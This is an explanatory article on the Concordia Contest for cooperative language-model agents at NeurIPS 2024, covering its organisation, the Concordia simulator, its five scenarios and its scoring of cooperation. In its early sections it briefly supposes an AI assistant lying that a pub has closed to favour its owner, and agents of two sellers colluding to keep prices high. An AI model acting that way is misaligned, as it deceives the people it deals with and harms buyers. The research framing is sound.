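# The Concordia Contest and other competitions for cooperative language-model agents

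## What the contest was and why it was held

The Concordia Contest was a competition for language-model agents at the 2024 edition of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the text-producing AI behind chatbots, to decide what to say and do over many steps. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, organised the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. Teams wrote agents, which the organisers tested alongside players the teams did not know in advance, in simulated social situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. The simulations ran on Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source library for playing out social situations in text, somewhat as in a tabletop role-playing game.

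Taehun Cha, a doctoral candidate at Korea University, won with an agent that looked for common ground among the other players while considering its own expected profit. Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, an independent entrant, came second, and Hyeonggeun Yun, of Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer, came third. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results post, *Concordia Contest*, lists 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams with an agent in the final evaluation.

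### The ideas behind the task

Suppose four friends want to watch a football match together, and each has asked a software assistant to agree on a place with the other three assistants. Two of the friends prefer the pub by the station and two prefer the pub by the river, but all four would rather have company than watch alone. This is a mixed-motive situation, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. It differs from chess, where the players' interests only conflict, and from carrying a piano upstairs together, where everyone's interests almost entirely agree.

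In one of the contest's five kinds of situation, players must pick a pub with friends, though each has their own preferences. Pubs sometimes close unexpectedly, so one player may know something the others do not. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe this situation in the organisers' full report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

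Each of the four assistants is a language-model agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. The language model takes in text and returns text. The scaffold is the code that stores memories, builds the prompts and turns the model's output into actions. In the pub case, a scaffold might record who gave way last week, include that record in a prompt, and have the model estimate what each friend would settle for before requesting the next message.

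Entrants wrote only the scaffold. The organisers gave everyone the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and limited how many times an agent could call it at each step. Smith and colleagues explain that these rules kept teams from getting better results by spending more, and ensured that differences between entries did not come from differences between models. The drawback is that the contest could compare scaffolds only on one small model. A design that helped Gemma 2 might add little to a stronger model that already reasons that way unprompted.

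The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which the contest page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, defines as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare (roughly, the good of everyone involved), across many settings and partners. In the example of the four friends, an assistant that always gives way will find its owner company but never at the preferred pub, while one that never gives way may leave its owner without company. A third might falsely report that the river pub has closed. Its owner then gets the station pub this week at the others' expense, and the other assistants have reason to distrust it next week. A better assistant might propose taking turns, and then keep to the arrangement when it is its owner's turn to travel. The contest page lists the skills that the contest would test: promise-keeping, negotiation,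 reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning (making bad behaviour costly).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. If a developer knows exactly which friends and pubs will come up in the tasks, she can write the right answers into her assistant's code so that it scores well without any skill at negotiation. To prevent this, organisers usually include a held-out test, a set of tasks they hide until the final evaluation.

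During the Concordia Contest's development phase, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and have it scored automatically on public scenarios. These scores appeared on a leaderboard but did not count towards the final ranking, which the organisers based on scenarios that entrants had not seen. Smith and colleagues describe entrants as working behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. For the final, the organisers changed the time, the place, the number of players and the players' behaviour, but kept the same five kinds of situation. Entrants therefore knew that their agents would have to haggle at some point, but not with whom or over what.

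### Why the foundation wanted a contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation promotes research into making advanced AI systems better at cooperation, with the aim of benefiting everyone. Macroscopic Ventures has committed $15 million in philanthropic funding to the foundation, which makes research grants, runs a summer school and supports doctoral students.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's case for studying cooperation between AI systems starts from the expectation that AI agents will increasingly act in the world and so will increasingly meet one another. In its strategy for 2024, the foundation argued that systems that are perfectly safe on their own can still contribute to harm through their interactions, and that only a tiny fraction of AI research looked at such interactions. The foundation wants to understand and control cooperation between AI systems, and chose "control" over "encourage"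 because some cooperation would be unwelcome. For example, two sellers' agents could cooperate to keep prices high.

The NeurIPS competition abstract, *The Concordia Contest*, applies this reasoning to language models. It predicts that people will use more and more personalised agents, and argues that it will soon be critically important for those agents to be willing and able to cooperate with other people and machines. It presents the contest as a successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which posed a similar challenge to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

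The Cooperative AI Foundation stated that its primary aim was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. Its secondary aim was to have participants build agents that cooperate in complex scenarios, as material for a technical report on which agent designs lead to more cooperation. By the organisers' own priorities, the contest could succeed by building that community even if the agents turned out to be poor.

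The Cooperative AI Foundation also had a more ambitious aim. It wrote on the contest page that it hoped to "establish consensus on metrics for cooperation". The pub example shows why there was no consensus already. One could judge an assistant by how often the friends end up in the same place, their total satisfaction, the satisfaction of the least satisfied friend, or how many promises they kept, and each measure could favour a different assistant. The foundation writes on its website that the skills making up cooperative intelligence need further research before anyone can fully define them. The organisers therefore had to pick a measure before the field had agreed on what to measure. Whether their choice became a consensus depended on other researchers using it.

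Measurement also mattered because skills central to cooperation can do damage, as the speakers point out in the description of the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. Understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive them, and being able to commit to a peaceful agreement also makes it possible to commit to a threat. The foundation therefore wants what it calls differential progress, meaning faster improvement in skills that raise social welfare in a wide range of settings than in skills that serve manipulation equally well. A score that recorded only who got their way would count the assistant that lied about the river pub as a success. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, discussed how and why to measure cooperation in his talk at the contest's NeurIPS session, *Measuring Cooperative Intelligence* (2024).

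### From the hackathon to the published report

The foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a warm-up hackathon for the contest from 6 to 8 September 2024, with a prize pool of $2,000. A hackathon is a short event at which people build software together. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), presented it as a chance to get a feel for customising agents in Concordia. Contestants did not have to attend, but some future teammates met there, and others found each other in the contest's Slack group.

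The dates of the contest proper differ from one account to the next, mostly because the plan changed.

| Step | Plan in the notice by CBMM | Plan on the contest page of the Cooperative AI Foundation | Outcome according to Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development phase opens | 10 September | 18 September | 15 September |
| Development phase closes | 31 October | 31 October | 15 November |
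| Final submissions due | no separate date | no separate date | 19 November |
| News to the best teams | 20 November | 20 November | no date |
| Public announcement of winners | not stated | at NeurIPS, December | at NeurIPS, December |

Accounts of the opening date differ by only a few days. The closing date slipped by about two weeks, and the change came late. *Call for participation* (Baarslag, 2024), an email sent to a research mailing list on 27 September, still gave 31 October as the deadline. Final submissions therefore came in one day before the organisers had originally planned to notify the finalists, leaving fewer than four weeks to run the whole evaluation.

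The cause of the delay is unclear, though the contest was evidently awkward to run. The foundation later described "significant logistical and technical challenges" in accepting entrants' code while the Concordia code was still changing. In a survey by Smith and colleagues after the contest, participants complained of bugs in the tutorial and of changes to the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their baseline scores.

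The contest held its session at NeurIPS on Sunday 15 December 2024. Vezhnevets, one of the simulator's core engineers at Google DeepMind, explained how it works in a talk titled *Introducing The Concordia Contest*. Chandler Smith later named the winners and presented the prizes in *Winner Announcement*. NeurIPS published the organisers' report a year later, in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of its 2025 proceedings.

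By then the foundation had already called the contest successful in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), citing its 197 participants and 878 submissions. These figures are decent evidence of reach, as is the list of more than 60 participants whom Smith and colleagues credit with notable contributions, including people at universities in Toronto, London, Bogotá and Beijing and at a Colombian bank. They are much weaker evidence of a community, because they don't show whether people kept working on the problem after the prizes were awarded. The foundation seems aware of this gap. In the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), the trustees explain that most of the effects they aim for will take years to appear, and that for now they mainly assess whether activities went well in the short term.

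### Prizes and computing

The Cooperative AI Foundation offered $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in credits for computing time. It intended the travel grants and credits for participants from under-resourced and underrepresented groups. These sums were small compared with the £657,000 in new research grants that the foundation awarded the same year. Top performers could also expect an invitation to co-author the report, which may well matter more to a doctoral student than a share of the prize money.

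Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, which the Cooperative AI Foundation attributes to Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship. If this figure and the original offer cover the same scheme, about a third of the offer went unused. That would be odd, because 14 of the 20 teams that answered the survey felt that limited resources had held them back, for instance in testing their agents or trying other models. Applications for credits closed on 5 October, less than three weeks after the planned opening date listed on the contest page, which may have shut out teams that formed later.

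The contest's rules on source code served the foundation's secondary aim. Every team in the final evaluation had to show its code to the organisers privately, and the organisers could withhold a prize from any team that would not release its code publicly. Without the code, the organisers would have had only the teams' own descriptions to explain why some agents did well.

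## How Concordia simulates a social situation

Each team's submitted code ran inside Concordia and controlled only one part of the simulation. The rest of the library determined, for example, whether an offer of two coins for an apple reached the seller and whether the buyer then had two fewer coins.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia mainly as a tool for research on societies. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, programs that simulate many people, to study how individual decisions add up to large-scale patterns. The simulated people usually follow hand-written rules or maximise some quantity. In Concordia, they act by querying a language model, so they can talk to one another and attempt anything they can put into words.

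In Concordia, a program called the game master decides what happens when characters attempt actions. It is named after the participant in games such as Dungeons & Dragons who describes the world and rules on the players' attempts. The game master also uses a language model. It sends each character observations, which describe what the character can perceive, and receives attempted actions in return. For each attempt, it writes an event statement that determines what actually happens. Observations, attempted actions and event statements are all written in ordinary English sentences.

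### One turn from start to finish

In each step of the simulation, every character takes a turn, in random order. At the start of a turn, the game master updates its record of the world and sends the character only what they could know. If Alice is at the pub and Bob is at a petrol station, Alice receives her own location but not Bob's.

Alice's agent adds the observation to its long-term memory, a growing list of sentences. This list would soon be too long for a prompt, so the agent relies on components, pieces of code that each track one aspect of the character, such as her plans or her money. A typical component searches the memory for relevant entries, has the language model summarise them, and keeps the result as a short statement like "Alice is at work". Other components need no language model, such as a hunger component that could count the calories in Alice's recent meals.

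Vezhnevets and colleagues write the update of component $i$ as

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

Here $p$ is the language model, $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the set of current statements from all the components, and $f^i$ is the code that turns these into a prompt. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its answer at random, with likelier answers coming up more often. The agent then joins the components' statements into one prompt, asks the model what Alice does next, and gets an action $a_t$:

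$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

The second formula does not include the memory $\mathbf{m}_t$, so something Alice promised last week can affect what she does today only if a component has retrieved it and included it in its statement. Much of an entrant's work was therefore deciding which components to write and what each should look up. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly later form of this design, in which many "context" components supply text and exactly one "acting" component chooses the action. The library already had both kinds when the contest began.

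The game master now takes Alice's attempt, adds what its own components record about the world, and works through a chain of prompts to reach an event statement $e_t$:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{z}_t$ stands for the statements of the game master's components. The game master stores the event in its memory, updates its components, and sends an observation to any other character it judges to have noticed the event. Finally, it checks whether the simulation should end.

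Vezhnevets and colleagues took the basic design of a Concordia agent from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people act as if answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. With an agent's simplest components, the language model continues a text about Alice in whatever way seems fitting for her and does not work out which action would benefit her most. An entrant who wanted an agent to weigh gains and losses had to write components or prompts that made it do so.

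### Free text and fixed quantities

A market simulation soon breaks down if characters can spend money they do not have. Concordia therefore lets the game master keep some facts, typically money, goods or votes, as grounded variables, which ordinary code stores and updates. If a character with three coins tries to pay five, the game master can rule the payment invalid and tell the character. A component then puts the current amounts into words so that the language model can use them to determine the next event.

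The designer can also specify whether a character answers with a free sentence, a choice from a list or a number. The code can then use a vote or a price without anyone having to interpret prose.

When free text has to change a grounded variable, the variable can stop matching the text. The component that tracked characters' possessions, for example, used the language model to work out what had changed hands. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), the developers added an option in September 2024 that stopped the component from ever increasing the amount of goods. A month later they fixed a fault that had crashed it whenever an attempted action contained a colon followed by a space.

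The main game master can start a second game master to run a conversation. The second one uses a faster clock, lets the characters exchange lines, and returns the resulting memories to the main simulation. Early versions let conversations run much too long, and from September 2024 the default limit was three steps.

### Giving each character a past

Before a simulation starts, Concordia gives each agent a set of memories. It takes a few biographical facts, such as age and gender, adds personality traits and some background on the situation, and has the language model write a backstory. The traits can come from a psychological scale or be everyday descriptions like "very rude". From the backstory, the model generates formative memories at different ages, which go into the agent's long-term memory.

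Smith and colleagues explain that every copy of an agent in the contest started with its own life history, including its personality and social position. Entrants could not write code for one particular character, because the same scaffold might have to play a patient merchant in one simulation and an irritable one in the next.

It is uncertain how much these backstories influence behaviour. Vezhnevets and colleagues left to future work the question of whether characters show the traits in their backstories, which they had not checked, so a character described as stubborn might concede as readily as any other.

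### A closed pub

In the contest's pub situation, which Smith and colleagues call Pub Coordination, players negotiate and share what they know during social scenes. The names, messages and circumstances in the following example are illustrative, but the order of events comes from the 2023 paper.

Ines, Callum, Joan and Dev can meet at the pub by the station or the pub by the river. A submitted agent controls Ines. The river pub has closed for the evening. A grounded variable stores this fact, so nothing the characters say can change it.

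At the start of Dev's turn, the game master sends him the observation that he has walked past the river pub and seen a notice on the locked door. The other three receive no such observation. Dev's agent stores the observation, and one of its components retrieves an older memory that Callum and Joan prefer the river pub. The language model then produces the action "Dev lets his friends know that the river pub is shut" from the combined prompt.

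This sentence doesn't specify whom Dev told. Suppose Ines is standing beside him while Callum and Joan are at work. The game master might decide that Dev spoke to Ines, in which case she receives an observation and the other two do not. It could equally decide that he messaged the whole group.

If only Ines heard Dev's message, her agent can pass the news on during her turn, or it can fail to see that Callum and Joan need it. The game master later asks each character to pick a pub from a list and checks the picks against the closure. If nobody has warned Callum and Joan, they go to the closed pub while their friends wait by the station. If everyone heard the message, the station pub is the obvious choice and Ines's agent has almost nothing to do. The difficulty of her agent's test therefore depends on the game master's ruling about who heard Dev.

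### Where a simulation can go wrong

Dev's sentence was ambiguous, but a game master can also misread a clear one. In early September 2024 the developers changed the game master's prompt to reduce what the release notes call "GM equivocation", presumably rulings that left the outcome vague. Smith and colleagues write that rerunning the contest requires only access to Gemma 2, which implies that the game master used the same small model as the entries. If so, some of what looks like poor play by the entries may be the result of the game master's mistakes.

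Some faults were ordinary coding errors. Until 13 November 2024, two days before the development phase closed, an error in a component that delivered payoffs kept some players from seeing outcomes on certain steps. An agent can't respond to a broken agreement if it never sees that the agreement was broken. An earlier error, fixed in June 2024, had occasionally caused memories to be lost.

An agent's actions can also contradict its dialogue, as participants frequently reported in the survey by Smith and colleagues. Ines may say "See you at the station" in a conversation and pick a pub some turns later. The language model generates each separately, from a separate prompt, and only the agent's memory and components connect the two. This is a problem for a contest meant to test promise-keeping, because a broken promise could come from a selfish strategy or from a component that failed to retrieve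 the promise. The other players can't tell which it was. Finding out requires going through the agent's log, where Concordia can store every component's statement along with the resulting action.

Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models are often quite sensitive to the exact phrasing of a prompt, and recommend running a simulation with many different incidental details and ways of asking the same question. If "Which pub does Ines go to?" and "Where does Ines spend the evening?" led to different choices, a result based on only one of them would be weak evidence about Ines's agent. The contest varied the incidental details by changing the time and place between the development phase and the final. This is a weaker check on phrasing, because a scenario can be moved to another town without rewording its questions.

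Another problem is that language models have been trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they stay loyal than if both betray. A model that recognises the puzzle may repeat what the literature says about it. Vezhnevets and colleagues mention the common remedy of keeping the incentives and changing the story, but they still list this problem, known as contamination, as unsolved. The contest's Reality Show situation runs this risk most directly, because its contestants play a series of small games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

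### Evidence that simulations resemble people

The 2023 paper gives worked examples, including a small-town election and four friends snowed in at a pub, but no experiment comparing a Concordia simulation with human behaviour, so it does not measure how accurate the simulations are. Vezhnevets and colleagues say the field's highest priority is to find the conditions under which results carry over to real life, and that researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether they do.

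They consider the best evidence to be a prediction about people in a new situation, followed by a measurement of what people actually do. For the closed pub, researchers could give the same information to groups of real friends and count how often the news reaches everyone. They give less weight to agreement with established theory and to comparisons between two models, which can show that one is more trustworthy without showing that either is trustworthy. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares a Concordia simulation with agents trained by reinforcement learning. This can show where the two simulations differ, but finding out which is closer to human behaviour requires data on humans.

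The indirect evidence in the 2023 paper concerns language models in general. Vezhnevets and colleagues cite Safdari and colleagues, who found that personality tests give reliable and valid results for some models under specific prompts. They also cite Argyle and colleagues, who found that models given a suitable backstory can reflect the attitudes of particular groups of people, but concluded that researchers must check this for each new question. A model may also reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience.

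A contest does not need all of this evidence. In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish using Concordia to model society from using it to compare AI systems, and place the contest in the second category. To rank two agents fairly, the organisers needed a game master that treated both alike, even if its world was unrealistic. Realism matters if someone wants to use the ranking to predict how an agent would act for real people, such as when arranging an evening for four friends.

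### Version 2.0 and rerunning the contest

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia on 4 July 2025. The organisers had run the contest on version 1.8.9, and the two versions differ enough that the choice between them affects any attempt to repeat the contest.

| | Version 1.8.9 (November 2024) | Version 2.0 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Game master | A separate kind of program from the characters | An entity made of components, like the characters |
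| Clock | Required | Optional |
| Ready-made agents | "Factories", functions that build an agent | "Prefabs", sets of components that users can copy and alter |
| Order of play | Part of the game master | A separate "engine", for taking turns or acting simultaneously |
| Saving | Could save some agents to a file | Can save a whole simulation and resume it |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025) describes these changes as making the system simpler and more unified. A designer can now alter the game master by adding or swapping components, such as one that strictly controls who hears a message. But version 2.0 also requires every component to have functions for saving and restoring its state, and it handles memory differently, so anyone with an entry from 2024 would have to adapt their agent before it could run.

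The situations need converting as well. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web application for setting up Concordia simulations without programming. According to the university's documentation, examples with custom game masters and payoff rules take up to 1,600 lines of Python, which gives a rough idea of the work needed to rebuild a contest situation.

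Even a careful conversion would create a new test, because a different game master may rule differently on Dev's sentence, and a different way of retrieving memories may change whether Ines remembers her promise. During the contest, on 8 October 2024, the developers stopped a widely used memory component from favouring recent or important memories, and warned that many agents might behave differently as a result. Entrants also developed their agents on versions earlier than 1.8.9, the one that Smith and colleagues give for the contest. Version 1.8.9 came out on 25 November, six days after the deadline for final submissions, and improved several baseline agents (the simple reference agents supplied by the organisers).

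The library has kept changing since version 2.0. In version 2.4.0, Google DeepMind (2026) removed the basic character's component for retrieving relevant memories, saying that it did not help much and could be confusing. Because of such changes, the United Nations University team published the exact copy of version 2.4.0 that it used to produce its results, including two small corrections to the game master.

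As a similar precaution, Smith and colleagues released the entrants' agents as a zip file and point to the stored copy of version 1.8.9. This should allow others to replicate the results if they use the same language model, though individual conversations could still turn out differently because the model draws its answers at random.

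## How cooperation was defined and scored

Anyone who reruns the contest gets a score for each agent, but the meaning of that score depends on how the organisers defined cooperation and how closely their scoring followed the definition.

Smith and colleagues built on a definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They added a wide range of co-players, because an agent that does well with accommodating strangers may fail with stubborn ones. They also considered only goals that an agent reaches through mutual gains, meaning outcomes that leave both it and the others better off. To measure this, they designed "cooperation-eliciting situations", in which an agent does well if and only if it uses the opportunities for mutual gain that arise. An agent's success in these situations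 is evidence that it cooperated, whereas in other situations it could score well by taking advantage of someone.

### Rules without rewards

In the contest's Labor Collective Action situation, workers decide each day whether to work or to strike for higher pay. How one worker fares depends on the rules, such as how many workers must strike before the boss raises pay, and on what the other workers do. The organisers separated these two factors, as the Melting Pot contest had done. They call the rules and setting a substrate. The submitted agent being tested is the focal agent, and the players the organisers wrote to accompany it are background players.

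Smith and colleagues model a substrate as an $n$-player partially observable stochastic game without rewards:

$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every possible state, a state being a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the day, the wage and who is on strike. The set $\mathcal{O}$ contains what the players can observe, with a separate part $O_i$ for each player $i$. A worker might see the pickets at the gate without hearing what the boss is telling his foreman. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every combination of actions, one per player, such as four workers striking and one working. The transition function $p$ describes what happens next:

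$$p : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{O})$$

The function $p$ takes the current state and every player's action, and gives a probability for each possible combination of next state and player observations. ($\Delta$ stands for the set of probability distributions.) The game is stochastic because $p$ allows for chance, and partially observable because players may see only part of the state. In Concordia, the game master fills the role of $p$. Because the game master relies on a language model to interpret what players attempt, nobody can write out the full rules of a contest situation as one can for chess.

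A player's strategy, $\pi_i$, gives a probability for each possible next action after any history of that player's observations and actions. For a contest entry, the team's scaffold and Gemma 2 together determine the strategy.

A stochastic game normally includes a reward function, which says how many points each player gets for each outcome. The substrate has none. Its rules determine what happens when three workers strike, but not how good that outcome is for anyone. The organisers add the evaluation only once they have combined the substrate with a set of players. They write this combination, a scenario, as

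$$G = \langle E, \rho, m \rangle$$

where $E$ is the substrate, $\rho$ is the strategy of the background players, and $m$ is the mode, either resident or visitor. The score $s(G, \pi)$ is a single number for how well the focal strategy $\pi$ does in scenario $G$. Changing only the background players produces a new scenario, so the same agent can score well among one set of workers and badly among another.

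To score cooperation, the organisers needed a rule for deciding which players were cooperating. They borrowed a simplification from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied group problems in which each person chooses between two options. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a magazine report on ice hockey players who would not choose individually to wear helmets, partly because many believed that a helmet put its wearer at a disadvantage. The organisers likewise divided the possible strategies in each substrate into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. According to the formal protocol, a focal agent's score depends on the proportion of all players in the group who use jointly cooperative strategies. If four of the five mill workers strike, the proportion is 80%.

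### Residents and visitors

In resident mode, copies of the focal agent form the majority. At the mill, the submitted code might control three of the five workers, with background players as the other two. In visitor mode, it might control one worker, with four background players. The background players in a scenario all follow the same strategy $\rho$, so each group contains only two strategies. This makes it easier to attribute a result to the focal agent, although groups of people are more varied.

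The modes come from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a behaviour survives in a population when a few members adopt a different one. Smith and colleagues want an agent's pattern of cooperation to resist non-cooperative strategies, remain stable whenever possible, and change only to a better one.

Resident mode tests resistance when the two background players refuse to strike. The three copies could still win the strike by themselves, so if they abandon it, the agent has let a minority end its cooperation. When the background players are willing to strike, resident mode tests stability, because only the copies can make the strike fail, for instance by mistaking each other's hesitation for refusal.

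Visitor mode tests whether the focal agent can adapt to the other players' customs. Suppose the four background players strike only after each has promised to do so at a morning meeting, while the focal agent tends to arrange strikes privately with one friend. Its habit is also cooperative, but no one else at the mill shares it. To do well, it must notice the custom and attend the meeting.

This shows whether an agent conforms to a group's custom. To show that it changes only for the better, a test would also have to place it in groups with a worse custom than its own and check that it does not copy them. Smith and colleagues describe no such visitor scenarios. Resident mode has a different weakness. Copies of one program reason alike, so an agent may coordinate well with itself through habits that no other team's agent shares.

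### The five situations

All five substrates offer the players something to gain together, but their interests conflict in different ways.

| Substrate | Possible joint gain | Conflict of interest | Skill tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Better results for both sides in a series of small games | In some games, a player gains most by betraying a partner who cooperates | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
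| Pub Coordination | An evening in company | Friends prefer different pubs | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | A sale that profits buyer and seller | A higher price takes from the buyer what it gives the seller | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Higher wages for all workers | A worker can keep earning while others strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
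| State Formation | Defence against raiders | Each village would rather the other bore the cost, and villagers make demands of their elders | Negotiation, persuasion |

The small games in Reality Show are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and contestants can talk before each decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to exploit a loyal partner and the fear of being betrayed both give a player reason to betray. Stag Hunt involves only the fear. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and neither gains by leaving a partner who stays, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to stay will hunt a hare alone. In Chicken, which involves only the temptation, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other will keep going does best to swerve. An agent that treats all three games alike will therefore make mistakes in at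 least one.

In Haggling, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over several rounds. A merchant who pushes too hard on price can lose the deal or damage a relationship they need later. State Formation is the most layered of the five, because the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance and each must also win over influential people at home. In one log, an elder called Ella appeals to a fellow villager for support, then presses for joint patrols before any talk of cultural exchange.

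A tag names a skill that the organisers expected a situation to require. Convention following, for example, means adopting shared norms or patterns that emerge during play. The social networks tag applies where relationships determine who influences whom. The organisers assigned the tags while designing the tasks, before any team competed, so they could not fit the tags to the results.

The tags don't quite match the skills the Cooperative AI Foundation had advertised. Negotiation appears in both lists, and discouraging antisocial behaviour is close to sanctioning, but no tag covers promise-keeping or partner choice. State Formation tests whether elders follow through on agreements, though neither of its tags reflects this.

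The tags also overlap heavily with the substrates. Haggling is the only substrate without the persuasion tag, and coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination. If every scenario inherited its substrate's tags, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether an agent struggled with hidden information or with some other feature of Pub Coordination.

### When a strike pays

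Smith and colleagues describe the strike situation in words and give no payoffs, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the structure they describe.

Five workers earn 10 coins for each day they work, Monday to Friday. On Monday, each either works or goes on strike without pay. If at least three strike, the boss raises everyone's wage to 16 coins from Tuesday. If fewer strike, the wage stays at 10. Either way, everyone works for the rest of the week. A worker's earnings for the week depend on how many of the other four strike:

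| Other workers on strike | Earnings if this worker strikes | Earnings if this worker works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 64 | 50 |
| 3 or 4 | 64 | 74 |

A successful strike is a mutual gain for the workers, since all five earn 64 coins if all five strike and 50 if nobody does. But for each worker, striking pays only when exactly two others strike, because only then does this worker's decision bring about the raise. Striking always costs 10 coins in lost pay. It earns a worker 24 coins, six extra on each of four days, if it tips the balance, and nothing otherwise. Writing $q$ for the probability that exactly two others strike, a worker who cares only about money should strike when

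$$24q > 10$$

so when $q$ is above about 42%.

Suppose the workers cannot talk, and each of the other four strikes independently with probability $x$. The chance that exactly two of them strike is then

$$q = 6x^2(1-x)^2$$

This is at most 37.5%, when $x$ is one half, so under these assumptions no value of $x$ makes striking worthwhile.

The workers can solve this problem by talking to one another. If three workers agree by name to strike, trust one another, and know that the other two will work, each knows that their own choice decides whether the strike succeeds. Each then earns 64 coins by striking and 50 by going back on the agreement. Persuasion and reputation matter because they can make such an agreement believable. But if the raise lasts only until Friday, a strike on Thursday costs each striker 10 coins and gains them only 6, so even a reliable group should not strike.

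In resident mode, three copies of the focal agent might win the strike even though two background players keep working. The copies earn 64 coins each, 14 more than without the strike, but the two who stayed at work earn 74 each. In a population where better-paid behaviour spreads, the strikers would gradually disappear. To prevent this, the copies would have to penalise freeloading, perhaps by refusing to help the two in a later dispute. The organisers' tag for discouraging antisocial behaviour refers to this kind of response.

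The condition that an agent does well only through mutual gain runs into trouble in visitor mode. Suppose the four background players always strike. The focal agent's choice then has these consequences:

| Focal agent's choice | Its own earnings | Earnings of all five workers | Proportion of workers on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 64 | 320 | 100% |
| Work | 74 | 330 | 80% |

When the focal agent freeloads, it earns more and so do the workers as a group, because three strikers are enough to win the raise and any others give up a day's pay for nothing. Only the proportion of strikers, the measure in the formal protocol, is higher when the focal agent joins the strike. The result changes again if the boss is counted, because the workers cooperate with one another at the expense of the boss, who pays for the raise and loses a day's production.

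Partners who respond to freeloading can restore the link between cooperating and earning. Suppose the boss cancels the raise at the weekend, and the four background players strike again on the second Monday only if everyone struck on the first. A focal agent that works both weeks earns 74 coins in the first and 50 in the second, 124 in all, while one that strikes both times earns 128. If the agent knew that no third week was coming, it could earn 138 by striking on the first Monday and working on the second. With partners who strike whatever happens, working both weeks would earn 148.

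Smith and colleagues list naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation among the patterns of human behavior on which they based their background players. An agent's individual earnings are a fairly good measure of its cooperation when it plays with conditional cooperators, but among naive altruists it earns more by not cooperating.

### Which score the contest used

The formal protocol bases the score on the proportion of players who cooperate, but the appendix to the same report describes a different method. There, Smith and colleagues state that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well individually, so the organisers could base cooperation scores on individual returns. In every environment, a language model acting as a reward model gave each agent a number based on the outcomes the game master had generated.

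The published scores are probably individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced before the contest that it would rank entries by their average returns, and Smith and colleagues call the formal protocol an ideal that the contest could only approximate with limited money and time. The central assumption in the formal part is that an agent can reach its own goal only insofar as it finds mutual gains. Smith and colleagues soften this in the appendix, where they write that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own performance, which leaves open the possibility that defecting sometimes benefited the defector.

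Using a language model as the reward model adds some uncertainty, because the model may misread who sold what to whom. The organisers' report does not compare the reward model's numbers with human judgements.

For their analysis, Smith and colleagues rescaled the raw scores so that 0 is the theoretical minimum of a scenario and 1 the maximum. In the mill example, a week's earnings range from 40 to 74 coins. A worker who joins a successful strike would get

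$$\frac{64 - 40}{74 - 40} \approx 0.71$$

and only a freeloader could get 1. A score well below 1 is therefore no proof that an agent failed to cooperate, because the theoretical maximum may be out of reach for an agent that does.

### The problem of comparing people's welfare

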